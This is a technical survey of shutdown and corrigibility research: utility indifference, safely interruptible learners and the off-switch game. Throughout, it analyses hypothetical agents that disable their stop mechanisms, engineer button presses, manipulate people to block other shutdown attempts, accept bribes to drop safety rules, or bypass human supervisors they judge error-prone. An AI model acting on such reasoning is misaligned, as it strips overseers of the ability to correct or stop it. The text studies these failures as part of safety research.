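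Armstrong and O'Rourke write the correction for a general change of goals as $W(\pi, R, h) - W(\pi', R', h)$. Here $W$ is the agent's own estimate of future reward, $R$ and $\pi$ are its reward function and policy before the change, $R'$ and $\pi'$ are those after it, and $h$ is its history so far. The payment error is the difference between the correction the agent receives and the correction that would balance the expectations on which it acts. Balancing those expectations is much easier than forecasting reward accurately, and not needing an accurate forecast removes what would otherwise be the largest source of error. But the correction has to balance the estimates the agent uses when it chooses, and several things can make these differ from the estimates used to calculate the payment.

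One source of payment error is that something other than the agent's decision process may calculate the payment. Armstrong concedes in his 2010 report that people are unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds into the required groups. The AI would do it better, but he considers it potentially dangerous to delegate the task. A system trained from data may have no explicit utility function, so its designers might have to train a separate component to estimate what it expects. Any disagreement between that component and the system's choices would then be a payment error. As a partial check, Armstrong suggests that if people have a cruder version of the AI's utility function that they can understand, they can use it to see whether the average values with and without the event still match.

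Approximation causes the same trouble inside a single agent. Suppose an agent estimates the value of carrying on by simulating 100 possible futures, whose values have a standard deviation of 20. Its estimate will typically be off by about 2. If it uses the same estimate to choose and to set the payment, the error cancels. If it runs 100 new simulations to set the payment, the typical payment error is about 2.8. The payment can also be based on better play than the agent expects of itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction for reward maximisers uses the best result achievable under the old reward. If that is 100 but the agent knows that its own play would earn only 90, the payment is 10 too high.

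The two valuations may also refer to different moments. A payment fixed at the start goes out of date as the agent's prospects change, as in the lottery example. Holtman credits Armstrong with the remedy of having the agent calculate the payment when the button is pressed. However, according to Arbital, an agent that keeps recalculating the payment may not approve of its future selves using a different value. It would then have a reason to interfere with the recalculation.

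*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that the effect of the payment can depend on the moment used to calculate it. Under one reading of utility indifference, the payment equals the utility a robot expects once it has reached a state in which people can press its button. For example, if the robot expects 100 by avoiding these states but only 60 once it is in one, a payment of 60 makes it indifferent to a press when it gets there. Beforehand, though, it would rather take another route or turn itself into a robot with no button. The paper calls this version "brittle" and suggests paying what the robot would expect if it avoided shutdown. In the example that is 100, so a robot already in the button state would gain 40 from a press, and no single payment makes it indifferent at both points. Soares and colleagues note that an agent with many decisions needs a bonus and a penalty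 for every partial history.

An agent that rewrites itself could also make the two valuations differ by changing its goals without updating the compensation. Armstrong's 2010 report treats the compensation as a filter applied to the utility function. Applying the filter twice gives the same result as applying it once, and Armstrong expects an AI to replace one filtered function with another unless it has some reason not to. He adds that this is not guaranteed, and that the filter should be centrally coded and easy to verify.

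Designers may also unbalance the payment on purpose. Armstrong's 2015 paper considers giving an agent a preference for learning new values and grants that this would destroy the "carefully balanced indifference", although the size of the effect could be calculated. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that the correction is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. To make it more stable, they suggest taking away only a fraction $1 - \varepsilon$ of the reward the agent expects after the change. The agent is then overpaid by the remaining share, $\varepsilon$, but they think that for small $\varepsilon$ it would probably behave as before.

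Their own example shows how small $\varepsilon$ has to be. A robot at the door of a concert decides who gets an over-18 wristband, and later it serves drinks, earning 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Half of the visitors are adults, and two visitors in three look their true age group. People check 1% of visitors, correct any wrong decision and fine the robot 1 for it. If the robot adds up its rewards, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 per visitor on average, compared with about 0.50 for going by appearance. The correction to its rewards cancels the expected income from drinks, so only the fines count. They average 1/200 per visitor if everyone gets a wristband and 1/300 if the robot goes by appearance, so the robot prefers to go by appearance, by a margin of 1/600 per visitor.

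If the robot keeps a share $\varepsilon$ of the drinks income, it gains $0.495\varepsilon$ per visitor by giving everyone a wristband, since that raises the income from 0.5 to 0.995 per visitor. This gain exceeds 1/600 once $\varepsilon$ is above 1/297, or about a third of 1%. The threshold is so low because the fines are rare and the drinks income is large.

### Learners that need no payment

For some learning algorithms, the correct payment is always zero. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied reinforcement learners that people repeatedly interrupt during training. In one example, a warehouse robot earns more for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it in. The robot may learn from this to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

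In a second example, an agent chooses between two routes. The first gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, and nobody interrupts the agent there. The second gives 1 at every step, but people may interrupt the agent by forcing it to take an action that earns nothing. Each step counts half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the first route is worth 1.8 and the second 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half the time on the second route, that route is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of its task therefore stays on the first route permanently.

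Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior, not in its observations or rewards. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with probability $\theta$, and its own policy otherwise. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of interruptions, its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. $\theta$ has to approach 1 as training goes on, so that the button becomes fully reliable.

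Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep an estimated value for each action in each state. After each action, they move its estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimate, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the one the agent takes.

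Suppose the best action in the next state is worth 10 and an interruption forces the agent to take one worth 2. Q-learning still uses 10 to update its estimate of the earlier action, so the interruption does not lower that estimate. Sarsa uses 2, and over time it learns to avoid situations that lead to interruptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke calculated that the corrective reward for Sarsa is the difference between the two values times the discount and the learning rate. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, that is 8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.72. For Q-learning they found it is zero, because an interruption changes the agent's policy but not its reward function, and Q-learning's value estimates do not depend on the policy the agent follows. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, after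 an interruption, it updates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

This balance is more robust than one that depends on a calculated payment, because a Q-learner uses the same stored value with or without an interruption. However, the proof holds in the limit of infinite training, in an environment where the agent can always return to any state and tries every action infinitely often. Before that limit, interruptions can still distort what the agent learns. If people always stop a robot at the same door, it gets little experience of what lies beyond and may take a long time to stop undervaluing going there.

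The proofs therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, and fewer as time passes. For Q-learning, the designer can make the share of ignored interruptions small from the start. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. In that proof, the agent obeys an interruption at step $t$ with probability $1 - 1/\log(t+1)$. With natural logarithms, this is about 93% after a million steps and does not reach 99% until about $10^{43}$ steps. A faster schedule may also work, but Orseau and Armstrong leave that open. They also leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and name policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly, as an unclear case.

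Arbital makes a more basic objection. Q-learning is interruptible because the algorithm assumes that the agent will always take the best action in future, so the agent cannot expect an interruption. A more general AI would probably understand that people can switch it off and that it would then achieve less, and Orseau and Armstrong's results do not cover agents that reason about themselves in this way. Being unable to expect interruptions can also be a drawback when they are planned. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people switch off every night at 2 a.m. It should not resist, but it should prepare, so that the interruption disrupts its current tasks as little as possible. They suggest that this may require a completely different solution.

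## What exact indifference fails to secure

If the designer sets the compensating utility exactly right, the agent won't give up any normal utility to raise or lower the chance that its shutdown button is pressed. But it may still destroy its own ability to shut down, or arrange for someone to press the button.

### Losing the ability to shut down

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, about to write the software that will run the heavy machinery. The software can either bring the machines to a safe halt when the shutdown button is pressed or ignore the button. Let $v_S(a)$, the counterpart of $v_N(a)$, be the shutdown utility that the agent expects after first action $a$ if the button is pressed. Theorem 6 shows that if one action is better by $\varepsilon$ on $v_N$ and another is better by $\delta$ on $v_S$, the agent prefers the first, however small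 $\varepsilon$ is and however large $\delta$ is.

In this invented example, leaving out the stop function saves the agent a little work, worth 0.01.

| Software | $v_N$ | $v_S$ | Correcting term | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts the machines | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the button | 100.01 | −1,000 | 1,100.01 | 100.01 |

Software that ignores the button lowers the agent's shutdown utility by 1,000, but the correcting term subtracts that utility, so it rises by 1,000, plus another 0.01 for the saved work. The agent therefore expects a net gain even if people press the button and the machines keep running.

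An error in the payment does not cause this failure. With a constant payment error $\eta$, the agent maximises $v_N(a) + \eta P(\text{press}; a)$, which does not contain $v_S$, so no constant adjustment to the payment would make the agent care whether its machines can stop. A tiny difference in normal utility can change the choice, however. If the software with the stop function gave 0.01 more normal utility, the agent would write that instead.

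Soares and colleagues trace the problem to a conflict between two of their requirements. The agent should build only machines that obey shutdown commands, but it should otherwise act exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$, and such a maximiser would take the extra 0.01. They also don't think the agent should put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else, since it might then use valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. They leave open how many resources it should be willing to use to preserve that behaviour.

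### Managing the news

The other failure concerns the button itself. Suppose an agent will see a coin toss that is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch, or build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. Nobody else will press the button.

With the exact correcting term, the agent values each action at the normal utility it expects given that the button is not pressed. If it watches, that is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the arm presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, so the expected utility given no press is the 10 from heads. After tails, the agent receives 10 in compensation. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

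This does not contradict the theorem that the agent gives up nothing to change the chance of a press. In that theorem, the agent compares actions by $v_N$, and the arm raises $v_N$ by changing which outcomes count as outcomes without a press. Soares and colleagues liken the agent's reasoning to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would indicate about the world. Critics say that theory recommends actions that are good news about the world even when they do not improve it.

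The agent prefers the arm by a margin of 5, so it would sacrifice up to 5 units to build it. A small payment error would not reverse this preference. With an error of $\eta$, the arm is worth $10 + 0.5\eta$, so watching becomes the better choice only if the designer underpays by more than 10. An underpayment that large would give the agent a strong reason to resist ordinary presses.

Rarer good outcomes make the incentive stronger. Suppose an agent's normal work is worth 100 and it can buy a lottery ticket for 1, with a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses, it expects 1,099 given no press. It would buy the ticket and be shut down in 999,999 cases out of a million.

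An agent that cannot reach its button could commit to doing damage after any disappointment, so that the programmers press the button for it. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent also has a reason to change the programmers if they tend to shut it down when it receives very good news under $U_N$.

### Comparing with what would have happened

The agent gains from the arm because it compares a press after tails with no press after heads. Soares and colleagues suggested counterfactual reasoning as a possible fix, where the agent compares each press with what would have happened in the same situation without it.

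Armstrong's random signal failure already provides a comparison of this kind, because the agent's compensation after a press depends on the cases in which the signal fails. The comments on *Double indifference is better indifference*, a forum post, give an example. An AI builds a helper and then goes dormant. The helper receives between 1 and 10 units of material, each number equally likely, and can make one paperclip from each unit. It can also press a button that changes the AI's goal from paperclips to staples. An honest helper makes 5.5 paperclips on average. If the helper presses the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer, the average without a press is 8, so compensation based on the cases without a press makes the scheme worth 8. Armstrong's compensation instead gives a successful press the same value as a press whose signal fails. The AI then gets an average of 3 when the helper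 receives 5 units or fewer and 8 otherwise, for an overall average of 5.5, so the helper gains nothing by pressing.

Two readers, Karl and lackofcheese, worked out another repair in the comments on *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014), Soares's post announcing the corrigibility paper. The agent chooses its first action as if the shutdown button will be pressed with a fixed probability $p$, whatever it does. For each observation, it weights the best normal utility it could then achieve by $1 - p$ and the best shutdown utility by $p$. Once the button has or hasn't been pressed, the agent maximises only the utility function that applies.

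The agent now gains nothing by building the arm, since tails is worth 0 in normal utility whether or not the arm presses the button. The rule must use the coin's actual result. If it gave the agent the average of 5 after every press, the agent would expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 with the arm and only 5 without it, so it would still build the arm.

This rule also gives the agent a reason to keep its ability to shut down. With $p = 0.5$, writing software that ignores the button would gain the agent 0.005 and lose it 500, so it writes the version that halts the machines. It would keep doing so until the saving exceeded 1,000, a margin that the original correcting term did not provide. But lackofcheese pointed out that the margin depends on the relative scale of the two utility functions. An agent that thinks it must take over the world to "save" it might decide that the subordinate agents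 it needs are worth building even without a way to stop them. A larger scale for $U_S$ would make this less likely, but $U_S$ would then dominate small decisions.

So8res rewrote the rule in terms of causal interventions. The agent imagines an outside intervention that sets the button's state without changing anything that usually influences the button. This seemed to meet all five requirements, although So8res expected to find other problems. Armstrong soon found one in the same thread. Suppose a press is certain and somebody offers the agent 2 units of normal utility if the button registers no press, in exchange for 1 unit now. Under the imagined intervention there is no press, so the agent accepts, expecting a net gain of 1, but actually loses 1. If the deal depended on whether people reach for the button, the agent would refuse, because the intervention does not change what people do.

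A further worry is that an agent with bounded computing power can only estimate these imagined outcomes. So8res called the dependence on one particular agent's expectations "weird/brittle" and suspected that another agent with the same utility function would exploit places where those expectations were known to be wrong.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a different counterfactual, based on a default policy. In their concert example, the robot's income from serving a drink would depend on whether the visitor would have had a wristband if the robot had always asked for ID. The robot cannot influence that, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. Armstrong and O'Rourke grant that this method does not help when people want the event itself to give them actual control over the agent, which is the purpose of a shutdown button.

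### Worlds in which the button fails

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* tests the repair by building the intervention into the button. A hidden die has a tiny chance of holding the button up and the same chance of pushing it down. Otherwise the button responds to people as usual. The agent's utility counts only the two rare cases, with normal utility when the die holds the button up and shutdown utility when the die pushes it down. The agent has no reason to press or guard the button, because doing so makes no difference in those cases. But it does have a reason to gather resources beforehand and put off important decisions until it knows which utility function applies.

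Such an agent makes bad bets. Suppose people reach for the button half the time and it almost always works. A bet wins 3 if people reach for the button and it fails, and loses 1 otherwise. The agent cares about normal utility only in cases where the button fails, so it values the bet as if it would win half the time, at 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. It takes the bet and almost always loses.

The other problem is more dangerous. If the button fails, people may try to stop the AI by other means, such as bombs. The agent gives special weight to the worlds where the button fails, so it has a strong reason to prevent these attempts, for example by psychologically manipulating people. An agent that is perfectly indifferent to the button may therefore resist every other way of stopping it.

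Both problems arise even when the agent calculates correctly. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent that gets a constant reward whenever some event happens, and cannot influence that event, chooses exactly like an agent that thinks the event impossible. It would bet against the event at any odds, because losing the bet would not change its reward. They present this as a useful technique and call it "effective disbelief". With a shutdown button, the agent plans as though nobody will ever succeed in switching it off.

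### An agent that changes its own estimates

Even exact compensation depends on the agent's expectations, which an advanced agent might be able to alter. *Example of double indifference* describes an agent whose current utility is 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Before the toss, people will swap these values and compensate the agent for the change.

If the agent believes that the coin is fair, both functions are worth 0.5, the payment is 0 and it expects 0.5 in total. If it first rewires itself to be certain of heads, its later self will value the old function at 1 and the new one at 0, so it will receive a payment of 1. By its present beliefs the toss is still worth 0.5, so it expects 1.5 in total. The agent therefore has a reason to damage its own judgement. False beliefs will lead it to worse decisions later, but in the example the extra payment outweighs that loss.

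The rewiring makes the payment 1 too high by the agent's original beliefs, even though nobody miscalculated. A smaller distortion causes a proportionally smaller error. For example, a later self that puts the chance of heads at 51% would receive 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02.

Double indifference adds a second compensation term when the agent changes how it estimates probabilities. This term subtracts the later compensation the agent expects after the change and adds the amount its original estimates would give. In the example it subtracts 1 and adds 0, so the agent expects 0.5 whether or not it rewires itself. If the agent has no further decisions to make, it has no reason either to distort its beliefs or to keep them accurate. If accuracy matters to a later decision, the agent has a reason to protect its beliefs, though it will still adopt a new estimator that it expects to serve it better.

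An agent could adopt a distorted estimator early on, knowing it would switch back before any real decision, just to collect the second payment for switching. Each second payment must therefore have all the later ones subtracted from it. Neither the second payments nor the subtraction is necessary if the agent's present estimates always equal the average of what it expects its later estimates to be. Double indifference protects the payment from one source of error, but, as noted in the comments on the original post, the agent will still accept bets at any odds that its utility function will not change.

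### Holtman's agent

Holtman thinks Theorem 6 is partly a product of its model, which places the agent's utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it. He makes the function part of the agent's machinery, inside the world, and has the agent use its current function to judge any change to that function. His adjustment works like the correcting term, except that it subtracts the value an agent with intact shutdown rules could achieve after the button is pressed.

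The agent now has a reason to preserve its shutdown rules. Suppose an agent with intact rules could score 40 after a press and one with altered rules would score 10. The payment subtracts 40 in both cases, so the agent loses 30 by altering its rules. But broken equipment lowers what even an agent with intact rules could score. If that score falls to 10, the payment subtracts only 10, and the agent loses nothing.

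Holtman's car factory example shows this. After a button press, the factory should make electric cars, but a physical process will disable the electric car line at step 10. The agent can prevent this at step 3 by making one fewer petrol car. It does not, and from step 10 the factory makes nothing.

His remedy is a penalty of 10,000 in any state of the world where an agent with the shutdown rules could score less than 5. The penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby. The agent now gives up the petrol car. It also builds an assistant that obeys stop signals over an equally expensive one that ignores them, where before it was indifferent. But the penalty secures only a minimum, so the agent would still let the achievable score fall from 40 to 6 in return for one more petrol car.

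Holtman also tried multiplying the payment by 0.9, which shows how a deliberate payment error can help. The agent then receives $0.9v_N + 0.1v_S$ after a press, so it regains some concern for shutdown. With a 50% chance of a press, it would give up about 53 units of normal utility to avoid the loss of 1,000 from software that ignores the button. However, if normal work is worth 100 and shutdown 0, it would also give up as many as 4 units to cut the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. In Holtman's simulation, the agent avoided building the unstoppable assistant but lobbied a little to delay the press.

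Other weaknesses remain even with the full payment and the penalty:

- **Interference that costs nothing.** If pressing or disabling the button leaves car production unchanged, the simulator finds that pressing it, disabling it and leaving it alone are equally good. If interfering lowers production by 1%, the agent leaves the button alone, and if it raises production by 1%, the agent interferes. Holtman therefore wants engineers to make interference expensive. For example, the agent could run only while it keeps receiving signed messages from an operations centre, so that disabling the button would mean breaking the encryption or attacking the centre.
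- **Bribes.** A visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its payment rule. It refuses 4 cars and accepts 6. With an extra penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, it refuses 5,004 and accepts 5,006. A very large penalty has its own cost, because the agent might spend heavily on protecting the function from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatens to change it.
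- **Machines the rules don't mention.** The shutdown rules count finished petrol cars. An assistant that makes only petrol engines breaks no rule, so neither the payment nor the penalty gives the agent a reason to make it stoppable. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer assistants they can control anyway, and suggests that society could keep the stoppable kind cheaper.
- **Wasted investment.** The agent upgrades its petrol line in the last step before a press that it knows is coming, and never uses the upgrade.

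Holtman proves that his agent acts on the intended rules before and after the button is pressed, provided that it can keep its reward function in its environment. He also reports a later finding that an agent can satisfy all the requirements and still lobby for other reasons.

### A conflict between indifference and sensible bets

The wasted upgrade and the bad bets have the same source, since an agent that plans as though no press will come misjudges anything whose value depends on one. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that a better payment cannot remove the difficulty entirely. The proof uses two conditions on an agent's preferences between actions:

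- **Sane pure bets.** If two actions lead to the same chance of a press, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference.** If one action has higher expected utility than another given a press, and also given no press, the agent prefers it, however the two actions affect the chance of a press.

To make a press more or less likely, an agent that violates weak indifference would accept less utility whether or not the button is pressed, which looks like a willingness to sacrifice utility for interference.

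The original example is about a courier who carries bets on the winner of a war between two countries. A reader's comment translates it into shutdown. The agent can behave alarmingly, which makes a press of the shutdown button likely, or reassuringly, which makes one unlikely. It can also choose long projects, which have value only if the button is not pressed, or short ones, which have value only if it is. The agent loses an extra 0.1 if it combines alarming behaviour with short projects or reassuring behaviour with long ones.

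| Action | Utility if no press comes | Utility if a press comes | Chance of a press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, long projects | 1.0 | 0.0 | 90% | 0.1 |
| Alarming, short projects | −0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.8 |
| Reassuring, short projects | 0.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Reassuring, long projects | 0.9 | −0.1 | 10% | 0.8 |

The two conditions then lead the agent in a circle:

1. Both alarming actions have the same chance of a press, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers short projects to long ones, 0.8 to 0.1.
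2. Reassuring behaviour with short projects beats alarming behaviour with short projects in both cases, 0.0 to −0.1 and 1.0 to 0.9. By weak indifference, the agent prefers it.
3. Both reassuring actions have the same chance of a press, so by sane pure bets the agent prefers long projects to short ones.
4. Alarming behaviour with long projects beats reassuring behaviour with long projects in both cases, 1.0 to 0.9 and 0.0 to −0.1. By weak indifference, the agent prefers it, and it is back where it began.

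With these probabilities, any extra cost above 0 and below 0.8 produces the same circle. The proof also extends to every utility function that values at least two outcomes differently.

Replacing weak indifference with a simpler condition does not help a defender who thinks it asks too much. Suppose the agent need only be indifferent between two actions that have equal utility given a press and equal utility given no press. Suppose also that action A has higher utility than action B in both cases, and that action C has A's utilities and B's chance of a press. The agent prefers C to B by sane pure bets, and is indifferent between A and C by the simpler condition. If its preferences carry over across indifference, it prefers A to B, as weak indifference requires.

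The exact correcting term satisfies the simpler condition, so an agent that uses it must sometimes bet badly. In the post's example, the agent accepts a bet that creates one paperclip if the button is not pressed and destroys a million if it is. It accepts even if the bet stays in a sealed container until long after the button has stopped mattering.

A defender could allow circular preferences, but such an agent might pay a little for each swap around the circle and end up with its original option and less money. An agent could also lack some of the four preferences, as in Thornley's proposal, but it would then violate whichever conditions require the missing preferences.

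Several readers would give up sane pure bets. One argues that an agent with a shutdown button shouldn't plan to secure good outcomes for itself after a press. Another imagines an AI choosing between careful medical research and a virus that makes people more intelligent but also stops them from ever wanting to shut it down. If a press is very unlikely either way, sane pure bets favours the virus. But an agent that ignores what happens after a press would risk a million dollars to win one cent on a bet that the button won't be pressed. Saving 0.01 of work by using software that ignores the button is the same kind of bet, and people bear the loss. A defender of indifference who drops sane pure bets therefore needs a separate limit on such losses, and Holtman's penalty for losing the ability to shut down partly provides one.

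Other readers would give up weak indifference. Like Thorstad, they think an agent should want to shut down when its users want it to. Another reader replies that an agent that also wants to keep running then has a reason to influence whether its users want it to shut down. It could do so by being helpful, or by letting them believe that it is.

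## The off-switch game: how much human error deference can bear

Utility indifference removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown but gives it no reason to want people in control. In the off-switch game, the agent has such a reason, because the person at the switch may know that its plan is bad. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose only goal is to maximise a human's utility, but which is unsure what she wants.

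The game has one round. The robot is considering an action, such as booking a holiday for its owner, that is worth $U$ to her. The human knows $U$, but she can't write down her preferences correctly for the robot, which has only a probability distribution over $U$. The robot moves first and has three options:

1. It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth $U$.
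2. It can defer, which means telling the human what it proposes and waiting for her answer. The result is worth $U$ if she lets it go ahead and 0 if she switches it off.
3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. Deferring is then worth $E[\pi(U)U]$ on average, acting is worth $E[U]$, and the robot's incentive to defer is

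$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

The robot defers when $\Delta$ is positive, and $\Delta$ is then its margin for deferring.

Deferring can be worth more than both acting and switching off only if the human's answer depends on $U$. If the robot treated a press as a random event unrelated to $U$, deferring would be worth a fixed fraction of $E[U]$, which is never more than the better of the other two options. For example, if the action is worth 10 on average and a random press stops it half the time, deferring is worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this case with the results of Soares and colleagues, whose agent could at best be indifferent to its switch.

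### Deferring to a human who never errs

A perfectly rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise, so deferring is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is always at least $U$ and at least 0, its average is at least $E[U]$ and at least 0, so $\Delta$ is never negative.

To find the size of $\Delta$, let $P = E[\max(U,0)]$ be the average benefit that the robot expects from the action, counting harmful cases as 0. Let $N = E[\max(-U,0)]$ be the average harm, counting beneficial cases as 0. Acting is worth $P - N$ and deferring is worth $P$, so deferring beats acting by $N$ and beats switching off by $P$:

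$$\Delta = \min(P, N).$$

If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both terms are positive and the robot strictly prefers to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as Theorem 1 and liken it to the theorem that information never has negative expected value, because the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive.

The theorem does not guarantee a large margin. Suppose the robot thinks every value of $U$ between −40 and +60 is equally likely. Then $P = 18$ and $N = 8$, so acting is worth 10, deferring is worth 18 and the margin is 8. If it instead thinks every value between −1 and +99 is equally likely, $P = 49.005$ and $N = 0.005$. The robot still prefers to defer, but by only 0.005.

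If the robot is certain of $U$, the margin disappears. When the action is worth $u > 0$, deferring yields $\pi(u)u$, which is less than $u$ unless the human is sure to say yes. When $u < 0$, deferring yields less than 0 unless she is sure to say no. By Corollary 1, a robot certain of $U$ therefore defers only to a perfectly rational human, and even then $\Delta = 0$, so deferring only ties with the best alternative.

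Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible for an autonomous car to show a big red off switch to an unaccompanied toddler it is driving to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is unlikely to understand a fault in its driving. A designer therefore wants a robot to defer only to people whose judgement adds something.

### How often the human may err

The simplest case has an action that is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and a human who makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$ in either case. If the robot defers, a good action goes ahead with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a bad one with probability $\varepsilon$, so deferring is worth

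$$10p(1-\varepsilon) - 10(1-p)\varepsilon = 10(p - \varepsilon).$$

Acting is worth $10p - 10(1-p) = 10(2p-1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p-\varepsilon)$, so deferring is better if $\varepsilon < 1-p$. Since $1-p$ is the chance that acting does harm, the robot prefers to defer only if it thinks the human errs less often than it would by acting. For example, a robot that is 90% sure its action is good expects 8 from acting. It expects 8.5 from deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time, but only 7 if she errs 20% of the time.

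Deferring must also be worth more than switching off, which requires $\varepsilon < p$. This condition matters when the robot thinks the action is probably bad. With $p = 0.1$ and a human who errs 20% of the time, deferring is worth −1 and acting −8, so the robot switches itself off.

For any belief about $U$, a constant error rate makes deferring worth $(1-\varepsilon)P - \varepsilon N$, and the incentive becomes

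$$\Delta = \min(P,N) - \varepsilon(P+N).$$

The tolerance for human error is therefore $\min(P,N)/(P+N)$, which is never more than one half. The table applies this to the two uniform beliefs.

| Robot's belief about $U$ | Acting | Deferring, no errors | Deferring, 1% errors | Deferring, 20% errors | Deferring, 35% errors | Error rate at which deference ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 17.74 | 12.8 | 8.9 | 30.8% |
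| −1 to +99 | 49 | 49.005 | 48.51 | 39.2 | 31.9 | 0.01% |

The robot with the second belief would bypass even an excellent supervisor who errs once in a hundred decisions. It would defer only to someone who errs less than about once in 9,800 decisions. Although both beliefs cover a range of 100 units and are equally uncertain in that sense, the second robot is almost sure that its action is good and unsure only how good, which leaves little harm for a human to prevent.

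A robot that is nearly sure its action is good can still defer if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 99% and −500 with probability 1%. Then $P = 9.9$ and $N = 5$, so the robot defers to anyone who errs less than about 34% of the time. If the bad outcome were −10, the robot would defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to arbitrary beliefs and to humans whose error rate depends on whether the action is good or bad. They represent a human who errs as a rational person who, with some probability, has exactly the opposite preferences. The robot's choice then depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each of those cases.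 Let $\varepsilon_+$ be the chance that she stops a good action and $\varepsilon_-$ the chance that she allows a bad one. Their formulas imply that deferring beats acting if

$$\varepsilon_+ P < (1-\varepsilon_-)N.$$

The left side is the benefit lost when she stops good actions, and the right side is the harm she prevents. A robot that is confident in its action tolerates the two errors very differently. With the belief of −1 to +99, it defers to a careless person who allows 90% of bad actions, as long as she never stops a good one. It bypasses a cautious person who catches every bad action but wrongly stops one good action in a thousand, because her mistakes lose 0.049 on average and she prevents only 0.005 of harm. This result is awkward for the designer because people who supervise dangerous systems are more likely to be cautious than careless.

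If the robot expects the action to do harm on average, its best alternative to deferring is to switch itself off. A robot that believes $U$ lies between −60 and +40 has $P = 8$ and $N = 18$, and it switches itself off instead of consulting a human who errs more than 31% of the time. This is usually safer than acting alone, but the robot still causes its own shutdown, and people lose the good actions they would have approved. A robot that expects 0 on average tolerates the most human error, since it defers to anyone who errs less than half the time.

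*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) puts two robots in the game and lets each ask for supervision. For some combinations of belief and human reliability, both robots defer. But when they are unsure whether one robot's best move depends on the other's, a robot can become more willing to defer as the human becomes less reliable.

### Errors that become rarer as the stakes rise

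People probably notice a disaster more reliably than a slight disadvantage. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" human who allows an action with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how noisy her choices are. At 0 she never errs, and as $\beta$ grows her choices approach coin tosses. With $\beta = 1$, she is wrong 27% of the time about an action worth 1 or −1, but only about 0.005% of the time about one worth 10 or −10.

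The robot can defer to this human at higher overall error rates, because most of her mistakes have small consequences. With the belief of −1 to +99, the robot defers until $\beta$ reaches about 0.66, when she errs in about 0.8% of cases. That is more than 70 times the constant error rate it tolerates. With the belief of −40 to +60, the tolerated error rate rises only from 31% to about 36%.

Theorem 2 covers any smooth policy $\pi$ when the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution:

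$$\Delta = \sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the robot's belief and $\sigma^2$ is its variance. The derivative $\pi'(U)$ is how fast the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and the expectation averages this rate over the robot's belief. $C$ is the event that the human corrects the robot. If $\mu$ is positive, the robot would otherwise act, so a correction means she switches it off. If $\mu$ is negative, the robot would otherwise switch itself off, so a correction means she allows the action.

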